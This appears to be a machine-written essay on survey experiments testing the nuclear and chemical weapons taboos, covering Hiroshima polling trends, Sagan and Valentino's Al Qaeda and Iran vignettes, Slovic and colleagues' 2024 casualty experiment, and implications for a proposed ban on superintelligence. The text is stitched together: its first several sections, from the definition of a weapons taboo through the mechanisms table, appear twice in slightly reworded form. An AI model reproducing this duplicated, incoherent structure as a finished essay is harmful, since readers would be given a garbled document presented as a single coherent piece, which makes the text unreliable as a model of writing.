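# Survey experiments on the nuclear and chemical weapons taboos, and what they imply for a taboo on superintelligence

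## What a weapons taboo is and how a survey experiment tests it

A weapons taboo is a prohibition on using a kind of weapon that people follow because they see its use as wrong or unthinkable, whatever the benefits. Scholars of international relations have described taboos on nuclear and chemical weapons, drawing mostly on archives, treaties and leaders' speeches. Since 2013, political scientists have also tested these taboos among the general public with survey experiments, which randomly assign respondents to different versions of a text or question and compare their answers. Many respondents approve of using the weapons. This result matters for nuclear policy, and it may also matter for a newer proposal to prohibit building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in essentially all cognitive tasks.

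### The decline in approval of Hiroshima

Before the experiments, the best-known evidence about the American public was a series of polls on the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Gallup first asked about it in August 1945, days after the attacks, and 85 percent of respondents approved. When Gallup asked again in 1990, approval had dropped to 53 percent, and it stayed between 53 and 59 percent through 2005 (Gallup 2005). In a 2015 poll commissioned by the political scientist Scott Sagan, 46 percent called the bombing "the right thing to do", according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) found that 35 percent thought the bombing justified, 31 percent thought it unjustified and a third were not sure. Sagan and Sinclair (2024), in *What do Americans really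 think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, call it too simplistic to read this decline as a nuclear taboo taking hold, as many people have.

The polls are hard to compare partly because pollsters kept changing the question. Gallup asked in 1945 about "the new atomic bomb" and in later decades asked people to look back on a historical event. In Pew's earlier survey, from 2015, 56 percent said the bombing was justified and 34 percent said it was not, but Pew ran that survey by telephone and offered no "not sure" option. Among people who took a side, the share calling the bombing justified fell less between the two Pew surveys, from 62 percent to 53 percent.

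A question that the Roper polling firm wrote for *Fortune* in September 1945 gives a better comparison, because respondents had to choose among several courses of action and researchers have since repeated it almost word for word. Valentino repeated it in 2012 (*Moral Character or Character of War?*, 2016), and Sagan and Sinclair repeated it with 2,000 Americans in June 2024.

| What the United States should have done | 1945 | 2012 | 2024 |
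|---|---|---|---|
| Bombed the two cities, as it did | 54% | 30.2% | 19.4% |
| Dropped one bomb on an unpopulated area first | 14% | 29.9% | 20.9% |
| Used no atomic bombs at all | about 5% | 19.8% | 36.7% |

In 1945 another 23 percent wished the country had quickly used many more bombs before Japan could surrender. By 2012 the share choosing that answer had fallen to 2.5 percent.

Sagan and Sinclair then reminded the respondents who had rejected any use of the atomic bomb that Japan was still refusing to surrender, and asked them to choose again. Just under 46 percent of this group would have ended the war at once and let Japan keep its government. About 19 percent moved to a demonstration strike, and 10.5 percent chose to go on bombing Japanese cities with conventional weapons. Among those who had first picked the demonstration strike, 82 percent accepted nuclear or conventional attacks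 on cities once they learned that the demonstration had failed. In total, 41.3 percent of all respondents ended up willing to drop an atomic bomb on a city, while over a quarter did not know what they wanted. Sagan and Sinclair conclude that the American public holds no strong nuclear taboo.

The 41 percent figure rules out a taboo that nearly everyone shares. The claim that fewer than half of the original opponents kept their position is less certain. Someone who would rather continue firebombing cities than use an atomic bomb has given up on sparing civilians but still objects to the atomic bomb. Counting those respondents, at least 56 percent of the opponents, or about a fifth of the whole sample, still refused nuclear weapons after the reminder. A test of the taboo has to distinguish objections to the weapon from objections to killing civilians.

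### The two taboos and the law behind them

Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, did most to establish the idea of a nuclear taboo. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines it as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. The taboo is a belief about first use rather than the record of non-use since 1945, because governments could have held back for other reasons. It applies to all nuclear weapons, from the smallest battlefield weapon to the largest bomb, which is why Tannenwald describes it as a "bright line". Senior American officials in the 1950s expected nuclear use to become acceptable. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept it as soon as people could get hold of the weapons. Tannenwald credits the taboo largely to the antinuclear movement, the United Nations and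 governments without nuclear weapons, which pressed for it despite Washington's objections.

The usual rival explanation is deterrence, the fear of a nuclear reply, but it has trouble explaining restraint in wars where nobody could have replied. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Tannenwald asks why the United States did not use a small nuclear weapon on Iraqi troops in the desert in 1991, when it would have killed few civilians and Iraq had no bomb. Britain did not use one in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using one. Tannenwald argues that no explanation of this restraint works without the taboo, but does not claim that the taboo explains all of it, and describes it as "not (yet) a fully robust prohibition". *Norms and Deterrence*, an earlier essay by Price and Tannenwald, makes the same argument about chemical weapons.

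The public's role in the taboo depends on internalization, the degree to which people hold a norm as their own conviction rather than merely repeating or obeying it. Tannenwald describes a taboo that exists at the level of the international community and allows that some countries have internalized it more than others. Tannenwald also counts public opinion as a possible source of evidence for the taboo, so a survey of Americans can support or weaken the theory, though it can't settle it. Leaders may refuse to use the weapons out of their own revulsion, even if the public would approve, or because they expect an outcry at home. Surveys of the public provide direct evidence about the expected outcry but only indirect evidence about what leaders feel.

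In *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Richard Price (1995) asks why chemical weapons, out of countless inventions for killing people, carry a special stigma. One biological explanation is that humans who recoiled from toxic substances survived, so the aversion is innate. According to Cole (1998), in *The Poison Weapons Taboo*, Price rejects this in favour of a political explanation, that authorities had no defence against such a weapon and wanted to keep it out of the contest for power. Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* traces the moral arguments from the Hague conferences at the turn of the twentieth century to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

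According to this history, an early legal ban shaped the revulsion against gas. The Hague Declaration of 1899 outlawed shells that spread asphyxiating gases before any army had used them on a large scale. During the First World War, according to an American Legion article (2013), gas caused controversy even when armies used it against soldiers, whereas other weapons aroused special disgust only when they struck civilians, the wounded or the shipwrecked. The stigma did not depend on the number of dead. After the war, defenders of gas argued that it killed fewer people than high explosives did, as *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) points out, but the association with poison outweighed that argument.

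International law restricts chemical weapons more tightly than nuclear weapons. Almost every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans both having and using chemical weapons. No comparable treaty binds the states that have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most countries from acquiring them but lets five keep theirs pending disarmament. In 1996 the World Court advised that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but it could not decide whether that applied to a state fighting for its survival. In 2017, 122 states backed a Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but the nuclear powers have not joined it. Survey respondents who reject a chemical strike may therefore be objecting only because it is illegal, whereas rejecting a nuclear strike is better evidence of their own views because the law is less clear.

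### Taboo or tradition

The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to call the non-use of nuclear weapons a tradition rather than a taboo, meaning a weaker restraint that rests on prudence, such as fear of setting a precedent or provoking retaliation. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* gives this reasoning: the consequences of nuclear use are so horrendous that they would ruin the reputation of any state responsible, and nuclear states deter themselves because they expect that damage.

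A taboo and a tradition are hard to tell apart in peacetime, since both lead people to say that nuclear weapons should stay unused. The difference appears when the benefits of use increase. In a series of scenarios, a nuclear strike might first offer nothing that a conventional strike does not, then save some soldiers, then save thousands, then win a war that the country would otherwise lose. Approval should start low and stay low if people hold a taboo, but rise if they hold a tradition, because a large enough benefit outweighs a worry about precedent. In *Atomic Aversion*, the article that opened this line of research, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) reported that Americans' approval rose.

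A defender of the taboo can reply that this standard is too strict. The security scholar Harald Müller would disagree, because he thinks a taboo allows no exceptions. But Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, two political scientists who have rerun some of the experiments, think a taboo can be conditional. People regard killing as taboo but still excuse it in self-defence. On this view, a person might sincerely find nuclear use abhorrent and still approve of it when the country's survival is at stake. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, describes how a taboo can stop constraining a person when it conflicts with another strong duty. One example is General George Marshall, who proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese in 1945.

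The conditional version is psychologically plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because its defenders can call any contrary result an exception. This is less of a problem when the scenario offers only a small benefit. The conditional version might allow people to approve of using the weapon to ensure national survival, but neither version should allow it for a somewhat better chance of destroying a target. People who approve for so little are not treating the weapon as taboo.

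History suggests that restraints on weapons can break down under pressure. In *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?*, Gibbons and Lieber (2018) compare the nuclear case with the twentieth-century norm against strategic bombing. They expect the future of nuclear restraint to depend on whether it rests on moral or strategic logic, and they think the norm of nuclear non-use is much more fragile than most analysts believe.

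### More than two mechanisms

Scholars in this debate often sort explanations into "rationalist" ones, about consequences, and "normative" ones, about what is right. Stacie Goddard and Colleen Larkin object that each label covers mechanisms that can have opposite effects. They illustrate this by asking what would happen if arsenals shifted toward accurate nuclear weapons with low explosive power.

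| Mechanism | What holds people back | Effect of precise, low-yield weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The destruction that retaliation would bring | Use may become more likely |
| Credibility | The belief that an adversary would really carry out its nuclear threats | Use may become less likely |
| Taboo | Nuclear weapons are uniquely objectionable | No change |
| Noncombatant immunity | The weapons kill civilians indiscriminately | Use may become more likely |
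| Contestation | The outcome of arguments between competing norms | Either |

For surveys, the most important contrast is between a taboo and noncombatant immunity, the principle that civilians may not be deliberately attacked in war. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with today's standard missiles, but might kill as few as 700 with precise low-yield weapons. Someone who objects to the civilian deaths would have much less reason to object to the low-yield strike, but someone who holds a taboo would object just as much, because the weapons are still nuclear. A scenario in which the nuclear option also kills more civilians cannot distinguish between these two people.

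Goddard and Larkin grant that the experimenters have mostly taken care over this, by varying the civilian death toll separately from the type of weapon. Their stronger objection is that people argue over norms and reinterpret them, and the side that builds the larger coalition decides what a norm forbids. On this view, a supporter of nuclear use who appeals to self-defence is invoking one norm against another, and scoring the answer as a "weak taboo" misses that. I would not discard the survey results for this reason, but I would read them more narrowly, as measuring how people respond to a scenario on first reading, before any campaign has tried to persuade them.

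## What a weapons taboo is and how a survey experiment tests it

A weapons taboo is a prohibition on using a kind of weapon that people follow because they see its use as wrong or unthinkable, whatever the benefits. Scholars of international relations have described two such taboos, on nuclear and chemical weapons, drawing mostly on archives, treaties and leaders' speeches. Since 2013 political scientists have also used survey experiments to test whether the general public holds these taboos. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups of respondents different versions of a text or question and compare their answers. Many respondents approve of using the weapons, which matters for nuclear policy and may also matter for a newer proposal to prohibit building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in essentially all cognitive tasks.

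### The decline in approval of Hiroshima

Before the experiments, the best-known evidence about the American public came from polls on the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Gallup first asked about it between August 10 and 15, 1945, days after the attacks, and 85 percent of respondents approved. Approval had dropped to 53 percent when Gallup asked again in 1990, and it stayed between 53 and 59 percent through 2005 (Gallup, 2005). In a 2015 poll that the political scientist Scott Sagan commissioned, 46 percent called the bombing "the right thing to do", according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). In Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025), 35 percent thought the bombing justified, 31 percent thought it unjustified and a third were not sure. Sagan and Sinclair (2024), in *What do Americans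 really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, argue that it is too simplistic to read this decline as a nuclear taboo taking hold, as many people have.

The polls are hard to compare, partly because pollsters kept changing the question. Gallup asked in 1945 about "the new atomic bomb" and in later decades asked people to look back on a historical event. In Pew's earlier survey, from 2015, 56 percent said the bombing was justified and 34 percent said it was not, but Pew ran that survey by telephone and offered no "not sure" option. Among people who took a side, the share calling the bombing justified fell less between the two Pew surveys, from 62 percent to 53 percent.

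A question that the Roper polling firm asked for *Fortune* in September 1945 gives a better comparison, because respondents had to choose among several courses of action and researchers have since repeated the question almost word for word. *Moral Character or Character of War?* (Valentino 2016) reports a repeat from 2012, and Sagan and Sinclair asked 2,000 Americans the question again in June 2024.

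| What the United States should have done | 1945 | 2012 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombed the two cities, as it did | 54% | 30.2% | 19.4% |
| Dropped one bomb on an unpopulated area first | 14% | 29.9% | 20.9% |
| Used no atomic bombs at all | about 5% | 19.8% | 36.7% |

In 1945 another 23 percent wished the United States had quickly used many more atomic bombs before Japan could surrender. By 2012 only 2.5 percent chose that answer.

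Sagan and Sinclair then reminded the people who had rejected any atomic bomb that Japan was still refusing to surrender, and asked them to choose again. Just under 46 percent of this group would have ended the war at once and let Japan keep its government. About 19 percent switched to a demonstration strike, and 10.5 percent chose to go on bombing Japanese cities with conventional weapons. Among those who had first picked the demonstration strike, 82 percent accepted nuclear or conventional attacks on cities once they learned that the demonstration had failed. In total, 41.3 percent of all respondents ended up willing to drop an atomic bomb on a city, while over a quarter did not know what they wanted. Sagan and Sinclair conclude that the American public holds no strong nuclear taboo.

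The 41 percent figure rules out a taboo that nearly everyone shares. The further claim that fewer than half of the original opponents held to their position is less secure. Someone who would rather go on firebombing cities than use an atomic bomb accepts killing civilians but still objects to the bomb. With those respondents included, at least 56 percent of the opponents, or about a fifth of the whole sample, still refused nuclear weapons after the reminder. A test of the taboo has to distinguish objections to the weapon from objections to killing civilians.

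### The two taboos and the law behind them

Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, did much to establish the idea of a nuclear taboo. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines it as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. The taboo consists of people's beliefs about such use rather than the record of non-use since 1945, because governments could have held back for other reasons. It covers every nuclear weapon, from the smallest battlefield weapon to the largest bomb, and so draws what Tannenwald calls a "bright line". Some senior American officials of the 1950s expected nuclear use to become accepted instead. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that this would happen as soon as people could get hold of the weapons. Tannenwald credits the taboo's development largely to the antinuclear movement,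 the United Nations and governments without nuclear weapons, which pressed for it over the US government's objections.

The usual rival explanation is deterrence, the fear of a nuclear reply, but that fear does not easily explain restraint in wars where the enemy could not have replied. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Tannenwald asks why the United States did not use a small nuclear weapon on Iraqi troops in the desert in 1991, when it would have killed few civilians and Iraq had no bomb. Britain did not use one in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using one. Tannenwald claims only that this restraint cannot be fully explained without the taboo, and describes the taboo as "not (yet) a fully robust prohibition". *Norms and Deterrence*, an earlier essay by Price and Tannenwald, applies the argument to chemical weapons as well.

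How much public attitudes matter to the taboo depends on internalization, the degree to which people hold a norm as their own conviction rather than merely repeat or obey it. Tannenwald describes a taboo that exists at the level of the international community, allows that some countries may have internalized it more than others, and lists public opinion among the places to look for evidence of it. A survey of Americans can therefore count for or against the theory, though it can't settle it. Leaders may refuse to use the weapons out of their own revulsion, even if the public would approve, or because they expect an outcry at home. Surveys provide direct evidence about the outcry leaders could expect, but only indirect evidence about what leaders feel.

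Richard Price, the main historian of the chemical weapons taboo, asks in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995) why chemical weapons, out of countless inventions for killing people, should carry a special stigma. One answer is that humans who recoiled from toxic substances survived, so the aversion is inborn. *The Poison Weapons Taboo* (Cole, 1998) reports that Price rejects this in favour of a political explanation, that authorities had no defence against such a weapon and wanted to keep it out of the contest for power. Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* follows the moral arguments from the Hague conferences at the turn of the twentieth century to the negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

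Early law shaped the revulsion against gas. The Hague Declaration of 1899 outlawed shells that spread asphyxiating gases. According to an American Legion article (2013), gas caused controversy in the First World War even when armies used it against soldiers, whereas other weapons aroused special disgust only when they struck civilians, the wounded or the shipwrecked. The stigma also didn't depend on the number of dead. After the war, defenders of gas argued that it killed fewer people than high explosives did (Goddard and Larkin, 2025, *Nuclear Shibboleths*), but the association with poison outweighed their argument.

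International law still treats chemical and nuclear weapons differently. Almost every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids both having and using chemical weapons. No comparable treaty binds the states that own nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most countries from acquiring them but lets five keep theirs pending disarmament. The World Court advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held for a state fighting for its survival. In 2017, 122 states backed a Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it. A survey respondent may reject a chemical strike simply because it is illegal. Rejecting a nuclear strike is better evidence of a personal conviction, because no equally clear rule forbids one.

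### Taboo or tradition

The political scientist T. V. Paul calls the non-use of nuclear weapons a tradition rather than a taboo, meaning a weaker restraint that rests on prudence, such as fear of setting a precedent or provoking retaliation. According to The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use*, he reasons that the consequences of nuclear use are so horrendous that any state responsible for them would ruin its reputation, and that this prospect leads nuclear states to deter themselves.

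In quiet times, a taboo and a tradition of non-use are hard to tell apart, since both lead people to say that nuclear weapons should stay unused. The difference shows when the benefits of use increase. A survey could describe a series of scenarios in which a nuclear strike first offers no advantage over a conventional one, then saves some soldiers, then saves thousands, and finally wins a war that the country would otherwise lose. Approval should stay low throughout if people hold a taboo, but rise if they hold a tradition, because a large enough benefit would outweigh their worry about setting a precedent. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013), the article that opened this line of research, reported that Americans' approval rose.

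A defender of the taboo can reply that this standard is too strict. The security scholar Harald Müller holds that a taboo allows no exceptions, but Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, two political scientists who reran one of the experiments, think it can be conditional. People regard killing as taboo and still excuse it in self-defence. Similarly, a person might honestly find nuclear use abhorrent and still approve of it when the country's survival is at stake. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, draws on psychological studies of trade-offs to explain how a taboo can stop restraining a person when it conflicts with another strong duty. His example is General George Marshall, who proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese in 1945.

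The conditional version is psychologically plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can call any contrary result an exception. This is less of a problem when the scenario offers only a small benefit. National survival might justify using the weapon, but under either version a somewhat better chance of destroying a target should not, so people who approve of its use for that reason are not treating it as taboo.

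In *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?*, Gibbons and Lieber (2018) compare the norm of nuclear non-use with the twentieth-century norm against strategic bombing, which gave way. They expect the nuclear norm's future to depend on whether it rests mainly on moral or strategic logic, and judge it to be much more fragile than most analysts believe.

### More than two mechanisms

Scholars in this debate often sort explanations into "rationalist" ones, about consequences, and "normative" ones, about what is right. Stacie Goddard and Colleen Larkin object that each label covers mechanisms that can have opposite effects. They illustrate this by asking what would happen if arsenals shifted toward accurate nuclear weapons with low explosive power.

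| Mechanism | What holds people back | Effect of precise, low-yield weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The destruction that retaliation would bring | Use may become more likely |
| Credibility | The belief that an adversary would really carry out its nuclear threats | Use may become less likely |
| Taboo | Nuclear weapons are uniquely objectionable | No change |
| Noncombatant immunity | The weapons kill civilians indiscriminately | Use may become more likely |
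| Contestation | The outcome of arguments between competing norms | Either |

For surveys, the most important distinction is between a taboo and noncombatant immunity, the principle that armies may not deliberately attack civilians. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos with current Minuteman missiles would kill three to four million people, and that precise low-yield weapons might reduce the toll to as few as 700. That reduction would remove most of the objection for someone concerned about civilian deaths, but it would change nothing for someone who holds a taboo, because the weapon is still nuclear. A survey can't distinguish between these two people if the nuclear option in its scenario also kills more civilians.

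Goddard and Larkin grant that the experimenters have mostly taken care to keep the two apart. Their sharper criticism is that the surveys miss how people contest norms. They argue that people reinterpret norms, and that the side that builds the larger coalition decides what a norm forbids. On this view, a respondent who justifies nuclear use as self-defence is setting one norm against another, and a researcher who scores the answer as a "weak taboo" misses that. The survey results still hold, but they measure only how people respond to a scenario on first reading, before any campaign has tried to persuade them.

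### How a survey experiment works

The Americans in the 1945 Hiroshima polls differ from Americans today in many ways besides their view of nuclear weapons. A survey experiment avoids this problem by comparing people within one sample at one time. The researcher writes a vignette, a short scenario often styled as a news story, in versions that match except for one detail, and a computer assigns each respondent a version at random. Because chance alone decides who reads what, the groups should be alike on average in age, party, temperament and everything else, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the detail. Researchers can also use vignettes to put people in situations that earlier polls had not. In 2015, Sagan and Valentino invented a war with Iran to recreate the choice of 1945, which the Hiroshima polls had never done, according to Stanford News.

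Suppose that 1,000 people take part, 500 for each version. In one version a nuclear strike and a conventional strike are equally likely to destroy the target, and 40 percent approve of the nuclear strike. In the other the nuclear strike is likelier to succeed, and 50 percent approve. The estimated effect of the military advantage is 10 percentage points. A fresh sample of 1,000 would give a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much such figures typically vary:

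√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 500) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from roughly 4 to 16 points. The advantage almost certainly raised approval, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain. With only 100 people per version, the same 10-point gap would have an interval from about −4 to 24, and the experiment could not exclude that the advantage made no difference. Under a taboo, the advantage should make no difference, so a small study's failure to find one is not enough to show that a taboo exists.

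The level of approval matters as well as the 10-point effect. In the example, 40 percent approved of the nuclear strike even when it offered no advantage, which is evidence against a widely shared taboo regardless of the size of the effect. The 50 percent who still said no when the strike did offer an advantage are harder to interpret, because some may think nuclear use unthinkable while others might approve if the advantage were bigger.

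Results also depend on whether the researcher asks about approval or preference. An approval question asks whether respondents would support a strike if the government carried it out, while a preference question asks them to choose between that strike and an alternative. The answers can differ widely. In Gallup's August 1945 poll, 85 percent approved of the atomic bombings, but when Roper offered alternatives a month later, only 54 percent chose what the government had done. Someone who prefers a conventional strike may still support a president who orders a nuclear one, and a mild dislike of nuclear weapons is enough to explain preferring the conventional strike. A taboo should show up in both answers, and most of all in a refusal to approve.

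### The proposed taboo on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Its signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson, according to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and there was "strong public buy-in". Some supporters of a ban want treaties modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. Opponents argue that a ban would be hard to define and enforce because nobody can say exactly where advanced AI ends and superintelligence begins.

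People could support a prohibition of this kind out of prudence, as they might support a speed limit, without holding a taboo. If they held a superintelligence taboo, they would regard building superintelligence that no one can control as wrong for anyone, whatever the advantage. This taboo would also forbid more than the nuclear taboo does, because it would apply to building the technology, while the nuclear taboo has never stopped states from building and keeping nuclear weapons.

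The weapons experiments are relevant to a taboo on superintelligence because both kinds of restraint require people to give something up. In the war scenarios, they give up soldiers' lives or a better chance of victory. With superintelligence, they give up the chance to build it before a rival, usually China in American surveys, and someone who believes the rival will build it anyway may see restraint as defeat. That belief should reduce support for a ban if the support works like a tradition of non-use, but make little difference if it works like a taboo. A poll that asks Americans whether they want superintelligence banned, without mentioning China, doesn't show which kind of support they have, just as the Hiroshima polls didn't show what Americans would say if the alternative were an invasion.

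## American experiments that trade nuclear use against soldiers' lives and military success

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, worked on three American experiments in which forgoing nuclear weapons had a drawback. In 2013 it lowered the chance of destroying a terrorist laboratory. In 2017 it meant losing about 20,000 American soldiers, and in 2019 it left a North Korean missile threat in place. Support for the nuclear option ranged from about a fifth of respondents to well over half, depending on the drawback and on whether the researchers asked if respondents preferred the option or approved of it. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment that varied the number of soldiers at risk across six levels, which makes it easier to see how that number affects the answers.

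### The Al Qaeda laboratory

Press and colleagues gave respondents in an online survey a mock news story about an Al Qaeda laboratory that was building a nuclear weapon. The American military could attack it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and expected both attacks to kill the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of destroying the laboratory. The conventional strike had a 90 percent chance in one version of the story, 70 percent in another and 45 percent in a third. People who cared only about civilian deaths therefore had no reason to prefer either weapon.

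When the two strikes were equally likely to work, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. The share grew as the conventional strike became less reliable, and reached about half when its chance of success was 45 percent. More people approved of the nuclear strike than preferred it. Another group read that the United States had already carried out the strike with nuclear weapons, and a large majority of them approved. Because some of them may simply have wanted to support the government, this version is a poor guide to what people would choose. It does give a good idea of how much outcry a president should expect.

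Press and colleagues conclude that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and shows few signs of regarding their use as "unthinkable". They attribute most of the answers to respondents' judgements of military usefulness.

The aversion to nuclear use is "weak" compared with a taboo, which would have kept support for a nuclear strike low in every version, but it looks substantial in other respects. When both weapons worked equally well, roughly four in five people chose the conventional strike, whereas people who saw no difference between the weapons would have divided about evenly. About half still chose the conventional strike when it had a 55 percent chance of leaving Al Qaeda's laboratory standing, compared with 10 percent for a nuclear strike. Some of them may have assumed that the military could try again, and so seen failure as less serious.

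The choice of target also complicates the result. In the scenario, Al Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon, so a respondent who finds nuclear use abhorrent might have wanted the strike because it made a worse breach of the taboo, a nuclear attack on a city, less likely. A laboratory making some other weapon would have given a cleaner test.

The opponents' reasons are better evidence against a taboo. Press and colleagues found that people who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This is the prudential worry behind a tradition of non-use. People do not always know or report their real reasons, but a later experiment by Sagan and Valentino supports the same conclusion. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*,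 a warning about precedent lowered support for nuclear use even when respondents also read counterarguments, while legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

### The invasion of Iran

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) recast the American decision of August 1945 to use the atomic bomb as a choice in a present-day war. According to Washington Monthly, respondents read a mock Associated Press article in which Iran violates its nuclear agreement, the United States imposes sanctions, and the Iranian air force attacks an American aircraft carrier, killing as many Americans as died at Pearl Harbor. Congress declares war, and Iran refuses to surrender unconditionally. By the time of the article, 10,000 American soldiers have died in a ground invasion.

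The Joint Chiefs of Staff then offer the president two options. American troops can fight on to Tehran, where about 20,000 more of them would be expected to die in the campaign, or the air force can bomb Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrendering. Three nationally representative groups read versions that differed in the type of bombing and the number of Iranian civilians it would kill. Respondents said which option they preferred, and then how much they would approve if the United States bombed the city.

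| Bombing of Mashhad | Preferred it to the ground war | Would approve of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 100,000 civilian deaths | A majority | About 60% |
| Nuclear, 2 million civilian deaths | Almost half | 59% |
| Conventional, 100,000 civilian deaths | A majority | More than for either nuclear strike |

Approval of the strike did not fall when the number of civilian deaths rose twentyfold, but the share who preferred it fell from a majority to just under half. At least a tenth of the people who read the version with 2 million deaths must therefore have approved of a strike that they would not have chosen. Sagan told Washington Monthly that he had expected Americans to value their own troops more than foreign civilians, but found the extent of it, a hundred Iranians for each American, "very disturbing".

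The conventional version helps separate the nuclear taboo from the norm of noncombatant immunity. Stanford News reports that a larger share approved of killing 100,000 civilians with conventional bombs than with a nuclear one. Some people therefore objected to the nuclear weapon itself, but most of those who approved of the nuclear strike were already willing to destroy a city. Their answers are evidence against both norms. A respondent who rejected the nuclear strike, however, might have objected only to killing civilians.

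Respondents in these three groups could avoid the bombing only by accepting thousands more American deaths. Sagan and Valentino wrote another version in which the United States could end the war through a negotiated settlement, much as it let Japan keep its emperor in 1945. Zhang (2017), reporting in the Harvard Crimson on a talk by Sagan, writes that support for nuclear use remained strong even with this option. Because the settlement would also have saved the soldiers, anyone who still chose the bomb was choosing to kill a city's population for a more complete victory, which is harder to reconcile with a taboo than bombing to save troops.

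Many people who supported a strike also blamed its victims. Among supporters, 84 percent held Iran's leaders morally responsible for the civilian deaths because Iran had started the war. Almost 70 percent agreed that the civilians were partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government. So these respondents used moral standards to justify the attack.

Sagan and Valentino's scenario left out several things that would probably make a real president's decision harder to support. In it, Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the Joint Chiefs made no recommendation. Washington Monthly expects that in reality, foreign policy experts would speak out against nuclear use as soon as anyone seriously proposed it. Other researchers have criticised the article's wording. The scenario has also become less hypothetical, because the United States and Israel began bombing Iran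 on February 28, 2026 (University of Houston, 2026).

### How many soldiers it takes

The 2017 experiment used only one figure for American deaths, so it could not show how support depends on that figure. Slovic and colleagues adapted the same scenario for 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024. Depending on the version, continuing the ground war was expected to kill 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 Americans, and a nuclear strike would reduce those deaths to zero. Another version gave no number and described the political tension and public opposition that fighting on would cause. In every version the United States would eventually win the ground war. Half of the respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and half read that it would kill 2 million.

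The percentages below are the shares of people who preferred the nuclear strike, calculated from the counts in the appendix by Slovic and colleagues. Each percentage is based on about 200 people.

| Expected American deaths in the ground war | Bomb kills 100,000 | Bomb kills 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| No number given | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| 8,000 | 35.5% | 31.9% |
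| 20,000 | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

As the number of American deaths rises from 100 to 40,000, support rises by 29 points for the smaller strike (95 percent interval about 20 to 38) and by 13 points for the larger one (about 4 to 22). Chance cannot plausibly explain either increase. The difference between the version with no number and the version with 100 deaths is less certain, because Slovic and colleagues added the version with no number about five weeks after the others, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two.

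The number of Iranian civilian deaths made almost no difference to approval until at least 8,000 American soldiers were at risk. With 100 soldiers at risk, more than a fifth of respondents approved of killing 2 million Iranians, or 20,000 for each American saved. With 20,000 and 40,000 soldiers at risk, approval was 10 and 14 percentage points lower, respectively, for killing 2 million Iranians than for killing 100,000. Some respondents explained that they had compared the death tolls and would accept killing 100,000 Iranians to save 40,000 Americans, but not 2 million. The public therefore cares more about the number of civilian deaths than the 2017 approval figures suggested.

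Support at 20,000 American deaths was also lower than in the 2017 study, where a majority preferred the smaller strike and almost half preferred the larger one. The two studies sampled different groups, so the lower support doesn't show that Americans became more cautious. Sagan and Valentino used a nationally representative sample. Slovic and colleagues recruited paid volunteers through the survey platform Prolific, in roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans, and about 85 percent of them had at least some college education.

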